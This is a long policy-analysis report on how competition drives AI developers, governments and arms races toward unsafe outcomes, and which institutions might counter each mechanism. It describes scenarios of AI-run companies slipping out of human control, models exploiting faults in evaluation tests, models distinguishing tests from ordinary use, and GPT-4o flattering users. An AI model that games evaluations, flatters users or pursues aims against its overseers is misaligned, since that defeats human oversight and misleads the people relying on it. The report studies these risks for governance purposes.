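OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules on how much protection a dangerous model needs, and both sets of rules take account of what other developers do. The fear is that the two companies will loosen their rules one after another, even though each would prefer that everyone kept them.

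OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself, and sets two capability thresholds for each. A model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified those safeguards.

However, if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm this and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer", and share information that supports this claim.

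OpenAI's stated reason is about risk, not lost sales. A rival's unsafe release raises the danger for everyone and limits how much OpenAI's safeguards can lower it. If criminals can already get help from another company's model, refusing to help them prevents less crime.

The requirement to stay more protective than the other developer limits how far standards can fall. Suppose safeguards are scored from 0 to 10, with OpenAI at 8 and a rival at 5. OpenAI may drop to 6, but a rival with the same rule can't respond by dropping to 4, because it would then be less protective than OpenAI. Two developers with this rule therefore can't drive each other's safeguards down to zero. But how far they can fall depends on the least careful developer. If a third developer has no such rule and its safeguards are at 1, both could drop to 2, unless they judged that this would increase the overall risk. Real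 safeguards differ in kind, so a company has some freedom in deciding whose are more protective.

Anthropic's old policy required it to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever anyone else did, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe a commitment to pause. The company replaced that approach with weaker commitments in February 2026. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July cites a "collective action problem". If one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

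An appendix to the policy sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor soon will | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| All competitors that have such models, or soon will, clearly have strong safety measures | Delay until its own measures are at least as good |
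| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Anthropic does not promise to delay if a reckless competitor is close behind, which is the case people fear most. It says it would "strongly consider pausing" in cases the table doesn't cover. If it justifies going ahead by arguing that others create much of the risk anyway, it must report how its models and safeguards compare with theirs. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must then approve the report.

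It is unclear whether the first promise already applies. A model is "highly capable" if it crosses the company's threshold for automated AI research, for instance because AI-driven research is doubling the pace of progress. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that on November 9 Anthropic judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The next day, it declared the threshold met, based on the models it expects to build. Even if Anthropic will soon have a highly capable model, the promise applies only if there is clear evidence that no competitor will, and such evidence may never exist because developers keep their best models private.

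Competition is central because without rivals, OpenAI would have no reason to use its clause, and Anthropic has promised to delay when it is alone in the lead. But competition is not the only danger. Anthropic now relies on "strong arguments" for safety instead of fixed lists of controls, and a company that judges its own arguments may improve those arguments more than its actual safety.

Both companies' policies say they would keep their strong safeguards if they were guaranteed that all serious rivals had them too, which is characteristic of an assurance game. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma could make the same promise, since it would never have to act on it if the condition were never met. Conditional promises also leave both equilibria of a stag hunt in place. If two developers each promise to be strict when the other is, they keep their word whether both are strict or both are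 lax.

Better evidence for an assurance problem is that Anthropic changed its policy in anticipation of one developer pausing while others continue. It writes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but seems likely enough to prepare for. A developer's expectations about what others will do affect its best choice in a stag hunt, but not in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

People disagree about how much Anthropic's policy changed. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that earlier versions already allowed the company to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. A commenter there replied that the old policy was presented as unconditional, so making it conditional was a "massive" change. The wording also matters to rivals, because a rival that would reciprocate can rely on an unconditional promise, but under a conditional one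 it must also consider what Anthropic expects it to do.

The other three experiments have weaker results. A developer that delays alone loses its place in the ranking, but if all developers delayed by six weeks, each would keep its place, so rank accounts for part of the disadvantage of caution. Freezing the rivals would also remove much of that disadvantage, because a developer could finish its safety work without falling behind. If every developer with a safety policy refused to loosen it, a newcomer without one might still outgrow them, depending on what customers want. Weak safeguards may attract hackers, but a bank might prefer a supplier whose models do not break into other people's systems.

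These results suggest that developers that want strong safeguards face an assurance problem among themselves and a threat of selection from developers that do not want them. The strongest rival diagnosis is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company would weaken its safeguards even if the others kept theirs. Under that diagnosis, the conditional wording makes the weakening look like a response to another company.

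Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that on November 30, Anthropic postponed the release of its newest model and limited employees' use of it. The company had found that its tools for detecting misuse were not good enough. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could last longer if progress was unsatisfactory by January.

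Nobody had guaranteed that rivals would wait, so with these payoffs, a developer in a pure prisoner's dilemma, or a distrustful one in a stag hunt, should have released the model. Anthropic may have waited because it lost little by doing so. Six weeks is short, and delaying a release does not stop the company from training its next model. Amodei still considers a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic also had its own interests to protect, since a model that helped criminals hack would have damaged the company.

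In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes a further way caution can benefit a company, a "Race to the Top" in which good practices attract staff and competitors then copy those practices. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and reports that those companies soon take more interest in it. If this is common, the payoff for being careful alone is higher than the usual matrix assumes. However, the evidence comes from the head of a company that benefits from the story, and he accepts that commercial pressure towards a race to the bottom is "very real".

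More evidence may come in January. If rivals release comparable models and Anthropic extends its delay anyway, fear of falling behind is not decisive, at least for delays of this length. The conclusive test would be a developer that knew all its serious rivals had strong safeguards and could profit by weakening its own. Keeping its safeguards would point to an assurance game, and weakening them would point to a prisoner's dilemma.

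### Losing influence to AI

In the second scenario, people hand over more and more work and decisions to AI until they can no longer take them back, even though nobody releases a single catastrophic model. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, describes a version of this in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*.

The scenario begins with software that helps managers run companies. The software soon does most of their work, and companies that don't use it fall behind. Automated companies in mining, construction and manufacturing start to trade mainly with one another, forming a "production web" that can run without anyone outside it. They replace their workers, give them generous payoffs, and sell cheap goods to everybody. Each company roughly maximizes production, but its real aims are encoded in a large network of parameters that no one understands.

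Regulators cannot follow the transactions, and the courts see no harm to consumers. By the time people realize that the companies' aims conflict with human survival, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies gradually use up things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch then varies which agents carry out the steps. In one variant, engineering is automated before management. In another, banks automate instead of being bypassed, and countries that loosen their regulations attract the companies and prosper, so stricter countries follow or lose importance. Every variant ends the same way, and Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to reach the same result whichever agents carry out the steps. Friends walking to a restaurant are a harmless example, since the group still gets there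 even if one friend wanders off or another takes the lead.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, doubts that competition is the main problem in this story. A company whose AI faithfully served its shareholders would also automate, join the trading network and produce about as efficiently as the others. Christiano asks when such a company would use its resources against its shareholders' interests. The owners in the story end up without profits and eventually without air, which can happen only if the AI systems are not doing what their owners want. Christiano therefore thinks that reliably aligning each system with its owner would basically resolve the problem.

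Critch replied that solving the problem takes both alignment and cooperation. Companies will deploy an AI system once it is reliable enough to give them an advantage, but preserving human control of the economy may require much more reliability.

The first thought experiment supports part of Christiano's case. A monopolist would also save money by replacing its managers with software. If it set the software to maximize production, and production was a poor measure of what its owners wanted, the owners could lose control of the company even with no competitors. But a monopolist could wait for better alignment without losing business to a rival, so competition may explain why companies accept systems they do not understand.

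Even if every existing company refused to automate, new ones could start without human staff and undersell them. Like the careless firms in the earlier market example, the newcomers could gain a majority without any manager changing policy. This experiment comes closest of the five to what Critch means by an agent-agnostic process.

A guarantee that other companies would not automate would have little effect on a company's decision to automate, because automation would still cut its costs. This is not necessarily a prisoner's dilemma, since owners may be delighted when every company automates, at least in the early years. Countries competing for the new companies are more likely to face one. Each would attract business by loosening its rules while the others kept theirs, but all could regret it if they all did so. The economic side is not mainly positional, because an equal improvement in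 every company would give customers more and cheaper goods. Freezing the other companies would let an automated one keep its lead but would not restore human control.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues more broadly that even incremental progress in AI could end in an existential catastrophe by eroding human influence over the systems society depends on. It holds that existing trends and incentives could be enough to cause this, without a hostile AI or a sudden breakthrough.

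Institutions serve people partly because they need them. Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on people's work. A general strike then threatens most of its budget, so it has to listen to the strikers. If AI companies later supply 90% of the revenue, the same strike threatens at most a tenth of it.

Christiano's remedy would not solve this problem. An AI that perfectly obeys its owner protects the owner, but a worker without shares or a citizen of a dictatorship may have no AI that answers to them. In the first experiment, a world government without rivals would still need its citizens less once machines did the work, so the harm could remain without competition or anybody gaming a measure. The cause would be a loss of bargaining power, which is not one of the five mechanisms. Competition could still speed up this loss, since governments that kept people in jobs for the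 workers' sake might fall behind those that did not.

The production web story is best explained by a combination of selection for automated companies and proxy gaming inside them. The strongest rival explanation is Christiano's, in which misaligned systems do nearly all the damage and competition is secondary. For gradual disempowerment in general, lost bargaining power may matter more than either selection or proxy gaming.

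One could decide between the first two by comparing automated companies in competitive markets with monopolies and public agencies that use the same systems. If owners and officials lose control equally often in both groups, competition explains little. If they lose it mainly in highly competitive markets, Critch is right to emphasize the pressure to produce. One could also check whether companies that insist on AI they can understand grow more slowly than companies that use opaque AI. If they don't, competition gives little reason to expect the companies with opaque AI to take over.

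Another uncertainty is whether people would let the process run to its end. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of scenarios of this kind, observes that they all assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. Johnson notes that there was a broad voter backlash against AI and data centres in the US midterm elections of November 2026, and the House Democratic leader had said that regulating AI would be a top priority. Voters can evidently still react, which a model of companies alone would leave out. But a reaction need not interrupt AI progress. In Critch's variant about regulators, governments also react, then give way when other countries offer looser rules.

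### Autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons find and attack targets without a human deciding on each strike. On November 21, 2026, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to work out a possible accord on them by 2028. They did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Around 100 countries wanted such rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports.

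People often describe this as a prisoner's dilemma. The defence minister in Cobben and colleagues' scenario would most like to accelerate alone. The next best outcome is verifiable limits on both sides, which would preserve rough parity, followed by an expensive race with a constant risk of accidents. The worst is accepting limits alone. When two AI models read this scenario, Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate and Claude Opus 4.5 chose limits.

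Real governments may not share the minister's ranking. The best place to start is the prize, which is largely positional. If all armies acquired equally good autonomous weapons at no cost, none would gain an advantage. But some effects would not cancel out. Fewer soldiers might be in danger, and governments might therefore go to war more readily.

Adaptation can keep the contest going. Suppose one army learns to jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot. The other army then has a reason to let its drones choose their own targets, since they would no longer need the link. The first army builds defences against those drones, and the cycle continues. As in any Red Queen race, one side's advantage would last if the other could no longer respond. Each round may also remove a little more human control, even if neither side wanted weapons without it.

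A country without military rivals would have much less reason to build such weapons, so most of the harm depends on rivalry. Some harm could remain without it. An army that rated its drones by the number of targets destroyed might end up with drones that classify too many things as targets. If every government refused to build these weapons, armed groups might still build them once the parts were cheap enough. For selection to be at work, these groups would also have to grow at the expense of states, which is less clear.

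The guarantee is the hardest experiment. If the contest were purely positional and the rivals equal, each would prefer limits to a race, because its rank would be the same either way and limits cost less. The minister has those preferences, and if each rival would still cheat when the other complied, the result is a prisoner's dilemma. But a country that expects to be ahead may prefer an open race even to limits that everyone obeys. Some of the largest arms producers opposed binding rules in Geneva. According to ABC News, Russia and the United States want fewer restrictions on developing these weapons.

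The best diagnosis is therefore positional competition between unequal rivals, kept going by a Red Queen race. If so, the leading powers may not be in a trap, because they prefer the race, though they can't all be right in expecting to win it. The people the weapons kill are worse off whether or not those powers are trapped. The strongest alternative is the prisoner's dilemma, in which the same governments would welcome effective limits on everyone but would break them if they could.

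The Geneva decision cannot settle this, because the talks took place under a convention that works by consensus. Any one of the 128 countries that have ratified it can block an agreement, so the outcome may reflect only what the least willing member would accept. A government might also oppose binding rules because it expects others to cheat. The slow spread of the weapons doesn't prove that governments are holding back, either. Activists say that drones that strike on their own have appeared in a few conflicts but are not yet widely used, and the reason could be that they don't yet work well enough.

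A serious offer of inspections would be more informative. A government that prefers the race would refuse limits even if it could check that everyone was obeying them. A government in an assurance game would accept the limits and obey them. One in a prisoner's dilemma might accept them too, but it would obey only as long as inspectors could catch it cheating and other countries would respond. The drafts that governments propose before 2028 should show which governments are interested in verification and which object to the limits themselves.

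### Scenarios by mechanism

The table adds several cases from earlier in the report to these three scenarios. "Main" marks the mechanisms that seem to account for most of the competitive problem, and "part" marks those that probably contribute. A dash means there is little sign of the mechanism so far, which is weaker than evidence that it is absent.

| Scenario | Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game | Positional competition | Red Queen race | Selection effect | Proxy gaming |
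|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers loosen safety policies because of rivals | Main, probably assurance | Part | Part | Part | Part |
| Production web | Part, between regulators | — | Part | Main | Main |
| Gradual disempowerment, where lost bargaining power may matter most | Part | — | — | Part | Part |
| Autonomous weapons | Unclear, possibly deadlock | Main | Main | — | Part |
| Two governments race to superintelligence | Main, but which game depends on the risk | Part | — | — | — |
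| Attackers and defenders look for software flaws | — | — | Main | — | — |
| Freelancers send more applications for the same jobs | — | Main | — | — | Part |
| Developers test many versions for a public leaderboard | — | Part | — | — | Main |
| GPT-4o flatters its users | — | — | — | — | Main |

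## Which institutions work against which mechanism?

Most rows of that table have marks in more than one column, so a single institution is unlikely to fix a whole scenario. But each mechanism depends on something an institution can change, such as the profit from defecting or what rivals believe about each other.

### Taking the profit out of defection

Players in a prisoner's dilemma defect because they gain by it, so a remedy has to remove the gain. Within a country, a court can do this by enforcing a contract. Barrett (1999) points out in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that no such authority exists between countries. A country can refuse to sign a treaty, or leave it after giving notice, so the treaty itself has to make membership worthwhile.

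The ozone layer protects every country, including those that do nothing to save it, so each country would do best to let the others give up the chemicals that destroy it. The *1987 Montreal Protocol* addressed this problem by restricting trade. Article 4 required members to ban imports of the main chemicals from non-members starting in 1990 and exports to them starting in 1993. Members could exempt a non-member that proved it was obeying the limits anyway, so the restrictions penalized use of the chemicals rather than failure to sign.

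Suppose that obeying the treaty leaves a country 4 units worse off on balance, and that each member's refusal to trade leaves an outsider 1 unit worse off. A country then does better to stay out if the treaty has two members, but to join if it has more than four. The trade bans thus turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Barrett describes the treaty's effect in the same way.

A trade ban also hurts the countries that impose it, so outsiders might not have believed the threat. Barrett thinks it was credible mainly because of leakage. If only members stopped making the chemicals, production would move to other countries, so members had their own reason to shut outsiders out. When Russia threatened to break the rules, the other members hinted that they would restrict trade, and this worked.

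According to the World Meteorological Organization, countries have phased out more than 99% of the production and use of the chemicals the treaty controls. The US agency NOAA (2026) reported that unusual weather had made this year's ozone hole the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. But the hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if the chemicals were still at their 2000 peak, and the ozone layer should recover later this century. It is hard to tell how much the trade bans contributed to this success, because if the threat of a ban works, countries never have to impose it.

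The remedy fails when punishing harms the punishers too much. Making almost anything causes greenhouse gas emissions, so sanctions for climate change might have to cover most of world trade. Barrett adds that cooperation is often hardest when there is most to gain from it, because only severe penalties would then deter free riders, and countries are reluctant to impose those. Countries also can't always rely on repeated play. Alder's grim trigger works only if Alder really would skip every test after Birch cheats once. When three or more players can renegotiate, they may prefer a new deal to endless retaliation, and a player who expects this may cheat anyway.

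Players may also turn down a better game when they have the choice. In *Tipping versus Cooperating to Supply a Public Good*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2015) let groups of five people vote on which of two games to play. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player could keep 5 or give it up, and every player received 2 for each person who gave it up. In the other, a tipping game, only those who gave up their 5 received anything from the others' contributions. If all five gave it up, the prisoner's dilemma paid each player 10, and the tipping game paid 10 in one version and 8 in another.

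Every group that chose the tipping game reached full cooperation. All the groups soon switched to that game when full cooperation paid 10, but only half switched when it paid 8. The groups that switched still earned more than those that stayed with the prisoner's dilemma. The groups that stayed had been cooperating better than the others in the prisoner's dilemma, which made them less willing to leave it. Negotiators could make the same mistake by rejecting a clumsier treaty that everyone would obey in favor of one that would be ideal if everyone obeyed it.

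### Making restraint believable

Players in a stag hunt don't need the threat of punishment, because each would cooperate if it expected the others to. In Papenhausen's model with a 20% chance of disaster, a government should pause if it thinks its rival is more than about 44% likely to pause.

Suppose the government is only 30% sure that its rival is honest. It then sends inspectors, who would catch a secret project 80% of the time and never accuse an honest rival. Out of 100 rivals, the 30 honest ones would pass, and so would 14 of the 70 cheats. After a clean inspection, the government can therefore be 68% sure (30 out of 44), and it should pause. If the inspectors caught only 40% of secret projects, a clean result would leave it 42% sure, and it should still build. In a prisoner's dilemma, it would build even if it were certain that its rival was honest, so inspections would help only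 by showing when to punish.

The United States and the Soviet Union used inspections in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*, each side first counted the other's missiles, then sent observers to watch their destruction. For the first three years, each could also make up to 20 short-notice inspections a year, and both monitored certain missile factories. The United States alone sent 129 teams to inspect the destruction, according to a history on the website of the Federation of American Scientists. By June 1991, the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

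The right to inspect ended in 2001, though satellite monitoring continued. In 2014, the United States accused Russia of violating the treaty with a new cruise missile, and in 2017 an American general confirmed that Russia had deployed it. Russia denied cheating and made accusations of its own. The United States withdrew in 2019.

More inspections might have settled the facts, but they probably would not have saved the treaty. Since the mid-2000s, Russia had complained that the treaty denied it weapons that neighbours such as China were developing. A government that wants the missiles even if its treaty partner has none is no longer in a stag hunt with that partner, and inspections cannot change that even if they reveal it.

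Commitments can also require less trust if they take effect only once enough parties have joined. The Montreal Protocol, for example, could not enter into force until its members accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the chemicals it controlled. Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, shows how to choose the threshold. He defines k as the smallest number of cooperators who are better off than if nobody cooperated, even when everyone else free-rides.

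If restraint costs a firm 4 and gives every firm, itself included, 1, then four restrained firms would break even and five would gain 1 each, so k is 5. A pledge that takes effect with the fifth signature cannot leave the signers worse off. But a sixth firm would still do better by staying out, because this example is a prisoner's dilemma, whereas in a stag hunt it would want to join. A threshold can also be too high, because if every party must sign, any of them can block the agreement.

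### Making rank cheaper to compete for

Schelling's paper opens with the hockey player Teddy Green, who had suffered a brain injury from a stick. In 1969, *Newsweek* asked why players still didn't wear helmets. Some were vain or feared ridicule, while others thought a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. One player said it was foolish not to wear a helmet, but that he didn't "because the other guys don't". Another, Don Awrey, announced that he would wear one whatever anybody said, but according to Schelling, anyone who watched the games on television knew he didn't.

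Hockey players almost always favoured a helmet rule when they voted in secret, according to a column in the Taipei Times (2005). If helmets make every player slightly slower, nobody's chance of winning changes, and everyone's head is safer. The National Hockey League made helmets compulsory in 1979, but only for players new to the league. The last player without a helmet retired in 1997.

Such a cap works on positional competition because it lowers the cost of the contest without changing the ranking. It fails if competitors can switch to something the rule doesn't cover. For example, AI companies with a limit on computing power might use the money they save to outbid each other for researchers.

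A tax covers more kinds of effort. To curb competition over houses and other visible goods, Frank proposes a progressive consumption tax. People would pay tax on their income minus their savings, at rates that rise with their spending. In the contest between Alder and Birch for a contract worth 100, each firm spends 25. If the government charged a dollar of tax on every dollar spent, each firm would spend 12.5 and pay another 12.5 in tax. Each would still have an even chance of winning and the same expected profit, but half of the money they used to waste would go to the public. The tax works only if the authorities can see what the firms spend.

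Reducing the reward for finishing first can also make a race less intense. *The Windfall Clause* (2019) proposes that AI firms promise in advance to donate a significant part of any extremely large profits for the broad benefit of humanity. The promise covers only profits so large that they would require an economically transformative breakthrough. A firm gives up little expected revenue by signing while such profits still seem remote.

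*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds this promise to the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which teams give up safety to win. With five teams, an enmity of 1, a μ of 2 and no knowledge of capabilities, the chance of disaster is 60%. Suppose the winner must donate half of its prize, and every team values a donated dollar at 60 cents, whoever donates it. Winning safely is then worth 0.8 instead of 1, and losing to a safe winner is worth 0.3 instead of 0. The gap shrinks from 1 to 0.5, and the chance of disaster falls to 36%.

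But if the teams don't care about the good causes, the chance of disaster stays at 60%. The clause halves the reward for overtaking a rival, but it also halves the prize a winner would lose in a disaster, and the two effects cancel out. So in this model the clause makes the race safer only if the teams value what the donations achieve. It would also do little about a race for military power or a place in history, which the winner cannot donate.

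### Slowing a race or helping one side

A Red Queen race continues because each side has to respond to the other's latest improvement. An agreement can remove that need by limiting the improvements each side makes.

The New START treaty did this for nuclear weapons from 2011. It limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on at most 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* says both countries planned to modernize their forces on the assumption that neither would exceed these limits. So neither had to add warheads just because the other might. US reports found no large breach, although Russia may have gone slightly over the warhead limit in 2024.

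The treaty expired in February 2026. If both countries loaded as many warheads as their missiles and bombers can carry, their deployed arsenals could nearly double. The Federation of American Scientists considers that unlikely but expects both countries to plan for the worst now that they know less about each other.

The limits capped the number of weapons but let the two countries keep competing to improve them. They also did not cover China. *The End of New START*, a fact sheet from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, cites US estimates that China's stockpile has nearly tripled since 2020, to a little over 600 warheads, and may reach 1,000 by 2030. US officials increasingly argue that limits on Russia alone ignore this growth. A limit can stop a Red Queen race only if it covers every side that the others feel they must respond to.

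In some races, one side should win, and slowing both sides may do harm. In the earlier example from computer security, attackers need three days to exploit a flaw and defenders need ten to test the patch, so users are exposed for seven days. If both sides took twice as long, users would be exposed for fourteen. Giving defenders the patch seven days before anyone else hears of the flaw would close the gap. Similarly, an AI company can let defenders use a powerful new model before its general release. The head start helps only if attackers don't find the flaws in the meantime and can't get hold of the early version.

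When the harm comes from safety checks that take a fixed time, slowing all developers is the better remedy because it reduces the progress they make during each check.

### Stopping careless firms from outgrowing careful ones

To counter selection, an institution must change which firms grow. The Montreal Protocol's trade bans also did this. Without them, producers outside the treaty could have taken over the business that members gave up, and more of the world's supply would have come from countries without limits, even if every member had kept its promise. The bans cut these producers off from customers in member countries. Members also had to discourage exports of the technology for making the chemicals and stop offering new subsidies or loans for exporting the equipment, which made it harder for new producers to start.

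This works when outsiders need the members' markets or technology. A country that makes and uses a product entirely at home can ignore a trade ban. For AI, the equivalent would be denying unlicensed developers chips, cloud computing or customers. It would fail against a developer with its own supply of all three.

Liability acts on growth more directly. In the earlier market example, careful firms grow by 10% a year and careless ones by 30%, so the careless share rises from 10% to 37% in ten years. If liability for the harm they did cut careless firms' growth to 5% a year, their share would fall to about 6.5% instead.

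However, a firm can't pay more than it has. Suppose a firm worth $10 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion a year, but the firm would go bankrupt after an accident, so its own expected loss is only $100 million a year. A careless firm could easily keep growing despite that. Licences apply before any harm occurs, so they avoid this problem if the licensing authority can recognize a careless firm.

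Owners can also protect a firm from market pressure, for instance if a foundation holds a controlling share and accepts lower profits. In terms of the Price equation, this affects transmission by keeping a careful firm from becoming careless, but it does not affect selection, because less careful rivals can still outgrow the firm. The protection may be enough for a few years, when companies' decisions matter more than their growth rates, but over decades the firm could become too small to make a difference.

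### Making a measure harder to game

Proxy gaming calls for better measurement or smaller rewards for doing well on a measure. Arms inspectors face the same difficulty as people who test AI models, because the other side knows what they are looking for. Under New START, each country could inspect the other's nuclear bases at short notice, which left little time to prepare. Inspectors could also check how many warheads were inside a missile, which is much harder to see by satellite than the number of launchers.

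Inspections stopped during the Covid-19 pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them. According to NTI, the US State Department said in three consecutive annual reports that it could not confirm without inspections that Russia was obeying the warhead limit. The unpredictable audits had supplied evidence that nothing else fully replaced, but only while the inspected country let the auditors in.

The INF Treaty had a different weakness, which was in its definitions. A country could use a fixed launcher to test a missile over more than 500 kilometres if it intended to deploy the missile on ships or aircraft. It could also use a mobile launcher to test a missile over a shorter distance. Dan Coats, then US director of national intelligence, said that Russia had done both with the same missile, and so had developed the banned weapon through tests that were each legal. Russia maintained that the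 missile could not fly more than 500 kilometres. If Coats was right, looking at each test separately would not have revealed the violation.

Using several measures can help if they have different faults. In the earlier example, one candidate model in 100 exploited a test's fault to gain 100 points, so a developer that tried 100 candidates had a 63% chance of including at least one such model. Suppose the developer adds a second test with an unrelated fault, which one candidate in 100 also exploits, and rejects any model that does far better on one test than on the other. The chance that any of the 100 candidates exploits both faults is only 1%. But if the second test is a reworded copy of the first, the same trick may work on both.

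Keeping questions hidden or changing them often also makes it harder to do well on a test without becoming good at the task. These methods stop working if the questions leak or if a model can distinguish tests from ordinary use. When nobody can build a good measure, the safest remedy may be to reward the measure less and rely more on judgement. OpenAI did something like this after the GPT-4o update, when it promised to let testers' doubts block a release.

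### Rewards and penalties in an AI race

Several of these remedies use penalties, but a government could also reward careful developers. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) compare penalties and rewards in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, using their earlier model of developers who copy whichever strategies earn most. They consider a short race, in which the prize matters far more than earnings along the way.

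Retaliation in kind does not help in this race. A developer that plays tit for tat is safe in the first round, so an unsafe rival gets ahead. Both are unsafe from then on and move at the same speed, so the rival keeps its lead and wins the prize.

Han and colleagues therefore add developers that are always safe but punish unsafe rivals by slowing them down, for example by refusing to work with them or reporting them to the authorities. Punishing also slows the punisher. If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, the dilemma zone runs from a 33% chance of a setback to 78%. When punishment costs the punisher as much speed as it takes from the rival, the payoffs imply these thresholds for a race of many rounds:

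| Speed lost by each side | Chance of a setback above which punishers outdo unsafe developers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 78% |
| 0.5 | 71% |
| 1.0 | 60% |
| 1.5 | 33% |

In the last row, the punisher and the punished developer both stop advancing once the punishment starts. Punishers still spread throughout the dilemma zone because they do well when they meet each other, while an unsafe developer that meets a punisher never reaches the prize. So even very inefficient punishment can work in this model, unlike in a standard prisoner's dilemma.

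Another strategy is to reward safe rivals by speeding them up, for instance by sharing knowledge or staff. If this slows the giver by 1.5 units of speed and speeds up the receiver by 3, givers do better than unsafe developers when the chance of a setback is above 44%. But safe developers that accept help without giving any always do better than givers, so givers remain rare. In most of the cases Han and colleagues tried, punishment reduced unsafe development at least as well as rewards. Rewards did better only when they slowed the giver a lot and sped up the receiver by much more.

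When the chance of a setback is below 33%, effective punishment suppresses risk-taking that benefits the developers, while rewards do not. Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are safer when nobody knows how large the risk is, and that punishment is better when the risk is clearly high.

This advice is doubtful for frontier AI. As in the earlier paper, the calculation leaves out harm to people outside the race, who may be the main victims if an unknown risk turns out to be large. The rewards also work by speeding up careful developers, so safety checks that take a fixed time would fall further behind development. A government could avoid this by paying developers for safety work instead of helping them develop AI faster.

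### Three mismatches

A treaty among today's leading competitors does little to limit selection if it doesn't bind newcomers. The INF Treaty did not bind China, and when President Trump announced that the United States would leave, he cited China's missiles as well as Russia's cheating. The day after the withdrawal, the US defence secretary said he favoured putting missiles the treaty had banned in Asia.

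An AI agreement could run into the same problem faster. Suppose its members grow by 10% a year, while a newcomer with 1% of the market ignores the rules and so doubles in size every year. In eight years the newcomer would have more than half of the market, even if every member kept its promise. Hockey's helmet rule instead bound newcomers and exempted players already in the league. It took 18 years to cover everyone, but nobody could escape it by joining late.

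Greater transparency can increase risk when developers are competing for rank. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, with two teams and an enmity of 1, publishing everyone's capabilities raises the chance of disaster from zero to 42%, because teams that know who is ahead have a reason to take more risks. Inspections under the INF Treaty, by contrast, gave each side a reason to keep destroying its missiles by showing that the other was doing the same. An inspector could avoid some of the danger of publishing capabilities by reporting only whether each developer is within an agreed limit. But that would not be enough for the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, which can pace only if they see each other's capabilities.

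Finally, a stricter target can make things worse if people are gaming it. In the earlier example, candidates vary in quality by 10 points, the test has an error of the same size, and one candidate in 100 has found a fault in the test worth 100 points. Suppose a regulator sets the pass mark at 20 points above average, then raises it to 40 after an accident.

| Pass mark, above average | Share of passing models that found the fault | Average true quality of passing models, above average |
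|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11% | 12 |
| 40 | 81% | 4 |

The higher mark eliminates nearly all the honest models and almost none of the others. If no model had found the fault, the higher mark would have raised the average quality of passing models from 13 to 22, as intended. The regulator should therefore repair the test before making it stricter.

### Remedies by mechanism

| Mechanism | Remedy | When it works | Typical failure |
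|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Penalties or trade bans that make defection unprofitable | Others can detect defection and are willing to punish it | Punishing costs the punishers too much, so nobody believes the threat |
| Assurance problem | Inspections, and promises that take effect once enough parties join | Each party really prefers joint restraint | A party comes to prefer the forbidden thing, or inspectors lose access |
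| Positional competition | Caps, taxes on effort, or a smaller gap between first and second prize | The rule covers the main ways of getting ahead | Rivals compete in ways the rule doesn't cover, or want rank for its own sake |
| Red Queen race | Limits on size or speed, or a head start for one side | The limits cover every side that the others must answer | An outsider keeps adapting, or the other side catches up with the head start |
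| Selection effect | Licences, liability, and denying careless firms markets or supplies | Careless firms lose their advantage in growth | Newcomers escape the rules, or firms can't pay for the damage they might do |
| Proxy gaming | Hidden or changing tests, surprise audits, several measures, weaker rewards | The measures have different faults, and auditors can see what they need to | The tests leak or share a fault, or a stricter target favours those who game it |

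## Which traps would the slowdown proposals of 2026 undo?

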